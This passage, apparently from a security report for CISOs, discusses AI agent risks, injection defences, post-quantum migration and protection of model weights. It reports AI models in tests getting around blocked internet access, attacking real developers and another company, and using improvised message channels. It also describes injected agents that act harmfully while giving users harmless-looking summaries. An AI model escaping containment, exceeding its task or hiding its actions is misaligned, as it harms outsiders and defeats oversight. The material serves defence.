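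| Internet access | Blocked, but the models got around it | On | Often on |
| Task | Hacking problems, some possibly unsolvable | A hacking problem, sometimes described wrongly | Office work or programming |
| Monitoring | Weaker safeguards than for public products | Nothing built to watch the test live | Often missing |

OpenAI (2026) had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. Because the filters were off and the task called for hacking, the tests provide very little evidence of how often an agent that sorts invoices would attack somebody, and the figure of nine runs out of 43 is certainly not an estimate of that.

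But the other conditions are less unusual. Many companies give coding agents internet access, and employees assign tasks that turn out to be impossible because a file or password is missing. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had correct instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters in its general-release counterpart, Fable 5. A company that runs an open-weight model has only the filters it adds itself.

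The OpenAI case is stronger evidence about containment, because the isolation was switched on and still failed. The models that broke it had exceptional hacking ability, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match them soon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the evaluation incidents. A similar increase in concern is reasonable for ordinary deployments. A CISO has good reason to plan for an agent that goes beyond its task, but no basis yet for estimating how likely that is.

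### A model of deployment and defence

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. Let A be the level of deployment, d the defensive spending, θ the AI's capability and λ a measure of how large losses are when an attack succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is A/(A + d), so it rises with deployment and falls with spending. The damage from a successful attack is λθA. Writing k for the product λθ, the expected loss plus the spending is

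kA²/(A + d) + d.

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to d is zero, which happens when (A + d)² = kA². The best spending is therefore

d = A(√k − 1).

If k is 1 or less, even the first unit of spending prevents less than one unit of loss, so the company should spend nothing. For larger products:

| Product k | Best spending | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Spending plus loss | Loss with no defence |
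| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | 1/2 | 2A | 3A | 4A |
| 9 | 2A | 1/3 | 3A | 5A | 9A |

When the product is 9, the company spends twice as much as it does at 4 and suffers fewer successful attacks, but its expected loss is still higher because each attack does more damage. With no spending, the chance of an attack in the formula is 1. Choi interprets this to mean that the extra exposure from AI is undefended, not that the company is certain to suffer a breach.

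### Why a better model can mean less deployment

Deployment also earns money. In Choi's model, each unit brings in θ + μ, where μ stands for things like staff training and better-organised work, and the cost of reorganising the company grows with the square of A. When k is above 1, the best level of deployment is

A = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Choi's example for healthcare, where breaches are expensive, sets both λ and μ to 2.

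| Capability θ | Value per unit of deployment | Security cost per unit | Best deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.90 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.32 | 1.68 |

Moving from capability 1 to 2 raises the value of each unit by 1 but its security cost by 1.17, so the company should deploy the better AI less widely. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It lasts until θ reaches λ, after which value grows faster than security cost. In retail, where Choi sets λ at 0.71, the paradox never occurs.

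For a CISO, the model's most useful result is the effect of lowering λ, which a company can do by restricting what its agents can reach. If the healthcare company at capability 2 lowers λ from 2 to 1, its best deployment rises from 1.00 to 2.17 and its profit, before the cost of the restrictions, rises from 0.50 to 2.36. Its defensive spending falls slightly, from 1.00 to 0.90. The chance of a successful attack rises from 50% to 71%, because the company has less reason to prevent attacks that do less damage.

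### How far to trust the result

The paradox depends on the assumption that a more capable AI gets more access. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that this shows only that excessive access is common, not that it grows with capability. If a company replaces an AI model and keeps the old permissions, damage need not grow with capability and the paradox disappears. Choi's model therefore supports reviewing permissions at every upgrade more than it supports avoiding upgrades.

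Choi also assumes that the chance of an attack doesn't depend on which model a company uses, but the test results contradict this. Upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut successful injections from 5.5% to 2.0%, which could outweigh some extra damage. But upgrading doesn't always help much. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 (20.0% against 20.8%), and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness.

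The model's numbers are too abstract to set a budget with. Choi derives λ from IBM's average breach costs by industry, $9.77 million for healthcare against $4.88 million overall, and few of those breaches involved AI agents. Deployment and spending have no natural units in the model, so a CISO can't look up whether the company's product is 4 or 9.

The basic model also does not cover an agent that attacks outsiders on its own, as in the Hugging Face breach, where another company had to clean up. An extension includes outsiders' losses. If these are 1.5 times the healthcare company's own losses, and a regulator can limit deployment but not improve the company's defences, zero deployment is best for society. That result is extreme, but it suggests that companies will give agents too much access when others bear the damage.

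### Limiting access compared with buying filters

David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. The Record notes the drawback that such a rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

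A looser rule keeps agents more useful by allowing each one any two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, seeing private data and sending something outside the company. An attacker generally needs an agent with all three to steal data by injection. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak case. Removing any one blocks the theft. For example, one agent can read customers' emails and choose from a fixed list of request types, while a separate agent looks up the account without seeing the email. The list has to be fixed because a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instructions across.

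This rule protects secrets but not everything else. An agent with no private data could still delete files or approve a bad invoice, so the company should also remove any tool the agent doesn't need for its task.

Filters try to recognise malicious text before the agent acts on it. Their main weakness, according to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, is that a small, cheap filter can miss an instruction disguised as a puzzle that the larger model behind it can decode, while a filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat sells software for running AI systems, but some sellers of agent platforms agree that filters are limited. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) quotes the company's chief, Mick McNeil, as saying that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection.

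This invented example compares buying a filter with limiting an agent's access. A company's agent faces ten serious injection attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success, and a successful one costs $1 million. A filter costs $40,000 a year. Limiting the agent's access costs $60,000, including the work it can no longer do, and reduces the cost of a successful attack to $20,000.

| Purchase | Total annual cost if the filter stops 90% of successful attacks | Total annual cost if attackers adapt and it stops 50% |
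| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Filter | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Limited access | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| Both | $101,000 | $104,000 |

The totals include expected losses. Limiting access is the better investment here, mainly because its value doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted to a defence have easily bypassed some defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Once access is limited, adding the filter costs more than it saves.

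The result changes if the agent needs broad access to be useful. If limiting access costs more than $72,000 a year, the filter is cheaper as long as it keeps stopping 90% of attacks. A filter also makes sense when some access is unavoidable, as with a browser agent that has to read arbitrary websites. But input filters don't help when an agent exceeds its task without any malicious text, while limiting access reduces that damage too.

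### Approval, logs and delay

A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier, deleting records, publishing code or emailing customers. In the AISI test, a human reviewer kept the malicious code out of the project, although AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

Approval fails when the person sees the wrong information. In the Gray Swan competition, thousands of attacks got an agent to do something harmful and then give the user a harmless-looking answer. Ordinary software should therefore show the approver the actual payment or file change instead of the agent's summary. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a malicious add-on hijacked a tool the user had already approved, so approving a tool once is not enough. People who have to approve a hundred routine actions a day will probably stop reading them,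 so approval is better reserved for the few that matter.

Logs should record what the agent read, what it produced and which tools it used. David C recommends watching for failed actions in particular, because an attacker usually needs several tries. Somebody also has to act on the logs. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message channel and gaining forbidden internet access. But the people handling a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this behaviour was, and the Hugging Face intrusion followed within days.

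A cheaper measure follows from OpenAI's finding about impossible tasks. Employees can tell an agent that reporting failure is acceptable, and the software can stop the agent after a set time or number of attempts. Nobody has shown that this would have prevented the July incidents, but it costs almost nothing and saves computing time.

Delay is the right choice when an agent needs broad access to be useful and a mistake would be irreversible. The company loses the agent's benefits while it waits, but it may later get a model that is harder to hijack. It rarely has to delay the whole project. An accounts department could start with an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments, while an employee releases each payment. The security team would plant 200 malicious invoices among the real ones, because processing ordinary invoices for months wouldn't test whether the agent resists prompt injection.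 If the agent handled all 200 correctly, the company could let it pay existing suppliers up to $500 at a time, with a daily limit of $5,000 enforced by the bank. Changes to bank details would still need a phone call.

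## Replacing encryption before the date of need is known

A company can cut back an AI agent's permissions in a few weeks, but replacing the encryption its systems share with banks, suppliers and customers takes years. Nobody can tell the CISO when the old encryption will fail. In early December 2026 American and British officials confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but did not name the algorithms. No insurer has loss records for this risk, so there is almost no data for the expected-loss method that worked for payment fraud.

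### What public-key encryption protects

Public-key encryption lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key, even if an eavesdropper reads every message between them. Browsers use it to open a private connection to a bank. Digital signatures, a related technique, let a computer check that a website or a software update comes from whoever holds a particular private key.

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography both depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. RSA, which dates from 1978, relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is a given large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer and uses shorter keys. To break it, an attacker has to work out how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. For P-256, a widely used curve, the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a machine running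 a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Each problem contains a repeating pattern, and anyone who knows how often the pattern repeats can calculate the private key. Ordinary computers have no known fast way to find this out, but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has yet built one that is big enough.

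NIST released its first three replacement standards in 2024. The main two are ML-KEM, for agreeing on shared keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices (grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) that no known quantum method solves efficiently. The new algorithms, known as "post-quantum cryptography", run on ordinary computers.

### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use, but the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other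 companies endorsed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had heard about the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so its confirmation is not wholly independent.

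On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no ordinary software patch can remove them, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding their methods. They had planned to switch to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

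Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. That is fair, but the companies' new schedule is probably more informative than their reassurance, because they have to pay to carry it out. Other companies shouldn't necessarily copy the schedule, since few have secrets as attractive to foreign intelligence services as a frontier laboratory's.

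### What an outsider can infer

An outsider can be fairly confident that the discovery is real and that it affects something in wide use. The officials and companies have not said which algorithms it affects, how much it weakens them, what an attack would cost or whether anyone else has found it.

Most of the public guesses point to elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That includes the smaller P-256 and Curve25519, which secure most connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum methods. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

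In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) trusts Valsorda's judgment but finds this evidence weak. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the agency might have published the same list without any new attack. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) similarly argues that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, and that leaving the others out doesn't mean they are insecure.

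Hurst is right that the list proves little, and several of the commentators who agree about P-256 are relying on that same list. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, has a separate reason, which is that a source he considers reliable told him P-256 was broken. So 256-bit curves are the best guess, based on one unnamed source and some reasonable inference.

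Cryptographers also use "broken" in a technical sense, for an algorithm that can be attacked in fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry out the attack in practice. If the discovery cut the work on P-256 from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, the imaginary machine would still need 40,000 years for each key. At 2⁸⁰ steps it would need two weeks. Valsorda thinks "immediate and widespread" could include an attack that only a few rich organisations could run today.

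The evidence on RSA is mixed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and says he was briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both can be right, since a quantum computer would eventually break RSA whatever the AI models found. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the newspaper for the broader claim that the discovery does not affect RSA at all, but the discovery could affect RSA without breaking RSA-2048.

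The companies could settle some of this without revealing their methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in July in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete, affordable attack is easy to verify, because outsiders can check that it recovers keys. Partial speed-ups are much harder to check. A laboratory could demonstrate a complete attack by publishing the private key for a public test problem. None has done so, which is equally consistent with an attack too expensive to run and with a decision to keep quiet.

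### The September factoring records

Three months earlier, AI coding agents had helped to break small RSA keys in public. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

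This was better engineering applied to a known method, and the usual formula for that method's running time gives a rough idea of what comes next:

| Key size | Work compared with 896 bits |
| --- | --- |
| 829 bits | one-seventh |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times |

Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which agrees with the second row. A company that finds such a key in an old router or door-entry system should replace it now. The records are close to irrelevant for the 2,048-bit keys most RSA users have. Only a new mathematical method or a quantum computer would close a gap of 35 billion, and engineers cannot forecast either one by extrapolating from past records.

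### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. Intelligence agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It was a leading concern in a G7 warning in September, according to *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026). A company can therefore replace its encryption long before anyone is able to break it and still be too late to protect traffic that has already been recorded.

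Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration will take, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. The company is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a company's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration to new encryption will take 5, and its current encryption will be broken in 12. The company will finish migrating seven years before the break, but some of its data will still be exposed, because 10 + 5 is more than 12. A contract it sends in year 4 must stay secret until year 14, but anyone who recorded it can read it in year 12. Everything sent between year 2 and the end of the migration has the same problem. To avoid it, the company would have to finish migrating within two years, or send only data that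 stops being sensitive within seven years.

If the data had to stay secret for 25 years, even an instant migration would leave a shortfall, because 25 years is longer than 12. The company can't take back what others have already recorded, so migrating would protect only what it sends from now on.

Signatures are different because a forged one is useful only while computers still trust the old key. This makes *x* roughly zero, so the company only has to finish before the break. With these numbers, it could wait until year 7 to start and finish in year 12.

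### When the break may come without notice

That seven-year wait depends on knowing *z*. There would probably be some warning of a quantum computer, since builders have to scale up from smaller machines and like to publish their progress. A CISO could decide in advance to speed up the migration once somebody builds a machine of a certain size. A mathematical discovery that breaks the encryption may come without warning, because an AI model could make it in an afternoon and whoever has it might tell no one.

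Suppose instead that the old signatures have a 5% chance of failing in any given year, whatever happened in earlier years. The figure is invented. The table shows the chance that they fail before the company finishes replacing them.

| Plan | Break known to come in year 12 | 5% chance every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start now, finish in year 5 | 0% | 23% |
| Start in year 7, finish in year 12 | 0% | 46% |

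Waiting adds no risk if the date of need is known, but it doubles a company's chance of being caught before it finishes migrating if the date is unpredictable. With an unpredictable date, even a company that starts at once has a 23% chance of being caught, and only a shorter migration would lower that. This is a reason to spend money on making changes faster as well as on starting sooner.

Methods of breaking ciphers have been kept secret before. IBM's researchers and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, in the 1970s, but academics published it only around 1990. Wang suspects that the NSA has known about the new weakness since 2015, but this is speculation.

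We also cannot rely on whoever makes the discovery to contain it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that OpenAI told its researchers to stop work that might break cryptography, and that the NSA has since imposed a halt on such research at the laboratories. Schneier expects OpenAI's restriction to help for only a few months, until open models catch up. GLM-5.3's short lag behind the leading closed models in hacking makes that plausible, though hacking and mathematics are different skills.

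### The value of waiting

Waiting has advantages, and the NSA has recommended it. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, it advised anyone who hadn't moved to hold off on major spending and prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms. If Valsorda is right about the curves, a company that ignored the 2005 advice and kept large RSA keys saved the cost of a migration and may now have stronger encryption than one that switched.

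Organisations that switch early can also choose a replacement that fails. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, and no production system was affected, but anyone who had built products around it would have had to start again. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, Green argued that this is close to the best time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing which ones to adopt.

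NIST's finished standards are a safer investment, though Schneier was at first surprised that anyone would rush to adopt them, since cryptographers have studied them for less time than RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography. Bellovin says the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026) reviewed the result and remains confident in its standards.

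Companies can also hedge by using a hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. If ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw, the company is no worse off than before, as long as the elliptic curve remains secure. This removes most of the case for delaying the switch to new key exchange.

For everything else, a rough calculation can show whether to wait. Suppose a company would spend $2 million to replace its certificates and the systems that issue them, but would save $300,000 by waiting a year, because products would be more mature and some equipment is due for replacement anyway. If a practical attack became public during that year, rushing the replacement would add $2 million in costs, and the company would lose another $4 million on average while it was exposed. Waiting is then cheaper only if the chance of an attack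 is below 300,000/6,000,000, or 5%. For equipment where waiting saved $1 million, the limit would be 17%.

The rush would be expensive because every company would start at once. If 100 companies need a contractor that can handle 20 migrations a year, the last of them waits four years before work begins. The queue lengthens *y* just when *z* has fallen sharply. December's announcements have probably started a mild version of this, since suppliers worldwide read the same advice in the same week. Soghoian calls panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades", and a company that starts before the panic avoids that expense.

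### Inventory, flexible systems and full replacement

An inventory records which algorithms each system uses to agree keys, sign data and issue certificates. The NSA recommends one in its advisory, and the company can't plan, price or prioritise any replacement without it. The inventory is worth making even if the new weakness proves trivial and quantum computers never arrive, because it would still reveal 1,024-bit keys and forgotten certificates that cause outages when they expire. It will also show how much of the work belongs to suppliers. A firm that runs its email and files on a large cloud service may need little more than a list of questions for its provider. For individual users, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, reduce the advice to keeping software up to date.

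The second job is to ensure that systems can change algorithms without a rebuild, which specialists call cryptographic agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility, more than faith in any one algorithm, as the measure of readiness, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of the migration. Hurst suggests asking a vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its own firmware. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. Asking costs nothing when a company is already buying equipment, and agility protects against a future flaw in ML-KEM as well as one in P-256. Rebuilding old systems just to make them agile is much harder to justify.

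Full replacement is the expensive part, but only some of it is urgent. Valsorda and Hurst disagree about the curves but agree on the order of work. Replacing key exchange comes first because it stops the harvesting, and for many websites and browsers this now takes only an update or a change of settings. Signatures and certificates come next and take longer, because adding a new trusted certificate protects nobody until every device stops trusting the old one. Where ML-DSA isn't available yet, Valsorda would use 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap.

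The inventory, the purchasing rule and hybrid key exchange where products already support it are therefore worth funding under almost any forecast. Replacing working hardware early is a bet that *z* is short. It makes most sense for companies with very long-lived secrets or devices that will stay in use for twenty years.

### Deadlines, costs and progress

Official deadlines leave ordinary companies more time than the headlines did.

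| Who set it | What it requires | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | New equipment for national security systems supports the new algorithms | 1 January 2027 |
| NCSC | British organisations finish their inventory and plan | 2028 |
| NCSC | They finish the most important migration work | 1 January 2031 |
| NCSC | They finish everything | 2035 |
| NIST (2024 draft) | Federal agencies phase out RSA-2048 | Discouraged after 2030, banned after 2035 |
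| NIST (2024 draft) | Federal agencies phase out P-256 | Banned after 2035 |

After the American warning, NCSC pointed organisations back to its existing timetable. NIST has called for faster migration, starting with high-risk systems, and for a re-evaluation of earlier projections. Its own draft may need re-evaluating because it would retire RSA-2048 before P-256, and that order is wrong if the guesses about elliptic curves are right.

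The best-known cost estimate comes from the White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), which put the federal bill at about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. Spread evenly, the annual cost is about 5% of the $13 billion the White House sought for civilian agencies' cybersecurity in 2025. For a company with a $10 million security budget, the same share would be $500,000 a year, enough to use up an average annual budget increase. Government systems are older than most, so this estimate is probably too high for a young company that rents its computers from a cloud provider.

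Progress has been quick where a few large companies control the software. By October 2025, post-quantum key exchange protected more than half of the human web traffic that reached Cloudflare's network, mainly because browser makers and Cloudflare had switched it on. Valsorda reports that post-quantum signatures are far less widely available. Adoption has been poor where thousands of organisations have to act separately. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address system. US agencies had a deadline of December 2009 to adopt it, and almost seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it.

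### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Bellovin says the NSA's threat model probably differs from his readers'. The agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much mind who reads his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. Most data breaches come from human error, according to IBM figures that Paoletto cites in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). Experts told Geller, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to move quickly.

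Even Valsorda, who puts migration ahead of everything else in cryptography, concedes that flaws like PHP2Shell might matter more. For an attacker who wants a company's customer records this year, exploiting an unpatched server is much easier than attacking P-256, and the new algorithms don't protect a server that someone has already broken into.

This is a strong argument against a $2 million emergency replacement at a company that patches its servers once a month. It is weaker against an inventory that takes a few weeks of staff time. The absence of past losses is also weaker evidence of low risk here than it is for prompt injection. Criminals have been trying to hijack AI agents for some time and have gained little. A mathematical break in encryption, however, would cause no losses until it worked, and could then expose thousands of companies at once.

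Organisations should base most of their spending on how long their data stays sensitive. A retailer whose order records lose their sensitivity within a year can rely on its suppliers' updates for most of the migration. A clinic that sends genetic test results to outside laboratories should ask those laboratories this month whether their connections use ML-KEM, because its patients will still want the results kept private in fifty years.

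## Protecting frontier model weights when others bear most of the loss

An AI laboratory that guards the weights of a frontier model mostly protects outsiders, who would suffer most of the harm if somebody stole the model and misused it. The expected-loss method assumes that whoever pays for a control also avoids the loss. This is largely false for a laboratory, so its CISO can calculate every figure correctly and still request too little money.

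### What a thief gains and who loses

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use and retrain the model without the laboratory's safeguards, as freely as anyone can with an open-weight model. The hardware is expensive, but a state or a rich criminal group could buy or rent it.

The theft is also permanent. A laboratory can change a stolen password, but it can't recall copied weights, and the thief can pass them on. The laboratory still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft.

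If its model weights were stolen, the laboratory might lose customers to a rival running the model, have to pay for an investigation and suffer damage to its reputation. If a foreign intelligence service took the weights and kept the theft secret, the laboratory might lose no customers. The companies and hospitals that the thief attacked with the model would bear the rest of the loss. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes worse scenarios, including a state using a stolen model for surveillance and military power, and an AI system copying its own weights out of the laboratory.

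### RAND's five levels

The usual terms for this problem come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
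| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Weights are still easier to guard than most secrets because they are one very large file. A laboratory can keep a few copies on closely monitored machines, give access to fewer people and limit how fast data can leave. A thief with a connection of one gigabyte a second could copy a one-terabyte file in 17 minutes. If the laboratory caps outgoing data at one megabyte a second, the theft takes almost 12 days, giving the security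 team that long to notice it. The text of a model's answers takes up far less space than its weights, so a well-chosen cap need not slow the service down.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some laboratories have also kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expects this to become rarer.

The budgets in the table date from before AI agents could do much of the work of a break-in. If an agent replaces several of the ten professionals at level 3, a group with less money can mount the same attack. A laboratory that met level 3 in 2024 may therefore have to stop more attackers than it planned for.

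### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments to apply stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model passed a set level of capability. It first applied its third tier, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. The security half of that standard requires models to be highly protected against theft by non-state actors.

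In the same month, Anthropic changed a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 now requires less protection against them than level 3 does.

Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company cited RAND's judgment that level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is an honest reason for not promising level 5, but the public now has fewer firm commitments to hold the company to. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

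Other laboratories' frameworks are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In 2025 Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security levels and recommended higher ones for models that could speed up AI research, while OpenAI wrote its own security standards. These documents describe what the laboratories intend to do. According to the FAR.AI talk, the laboratories don't say publicly which level they have reached, so outsiders have to estimate it.

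Better evidence may come from the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which Anthropic has given "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A published rating from an assessor with that access would be more useful than another version of the policy. In August, Anthropic admitted to a "failure of operational security" after Claude models reached real computer systems from a test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Nobody stole weights in those incidents, but an outside supplier had misconfigured the environment, and two months later suppliers were the weak point again.

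### An intrusion and an arrest

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. The agents entered through software that Anthropic buys from other companies and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about its advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic said the agents never reached source code or weights, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

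Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral is a few months old and sells security, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying a supplier's. If that is true, the incident is mildly reassuring about the systems closest to the weights but worrying about everything around them.

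The second case involved an insider. OpenAI found a recording device behind a conference-room television on 30 September, and police arrested one of its engineers in October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "no indications" that the engineer took weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported that the engineer later pleaded not guilty. OpenAI made its statement while the FBI was still investigating, and a lack of indications doesn't rule out a theft that left no trace.

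A microphone would be of little use for stealing weights, but it could reveal how a laboratory trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats this know-how as a separate target and sets out 44 ways to attack it and five security levels for it. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. RAND says know-how is far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, messages and people's heads, while weights can be kept in one guarded place. Both October cases concerned places where this know-how circulates, so something valuable may have been at risk even though no weights were stolen.

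### Six weeks of delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company delayed it mainly to make the weights more secure and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

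The six-week delay applies to the model's pretraining, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Johnson mistakenly describes it as a delay to the model's release. The pause on new releases is separate and lasts until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the delay might also have made little difference to Anthropic if it had just finished pretraining other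 models and needed its computers for later stages of training.

The two or three days measure only the delay to capabilities. The security benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. That may be enough time to remove spare copies, restrict suppliers and tighten access before the new weights exist, but it is hardly enough to rebuild a data centre to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

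### Why a laboratory's own budget falls short

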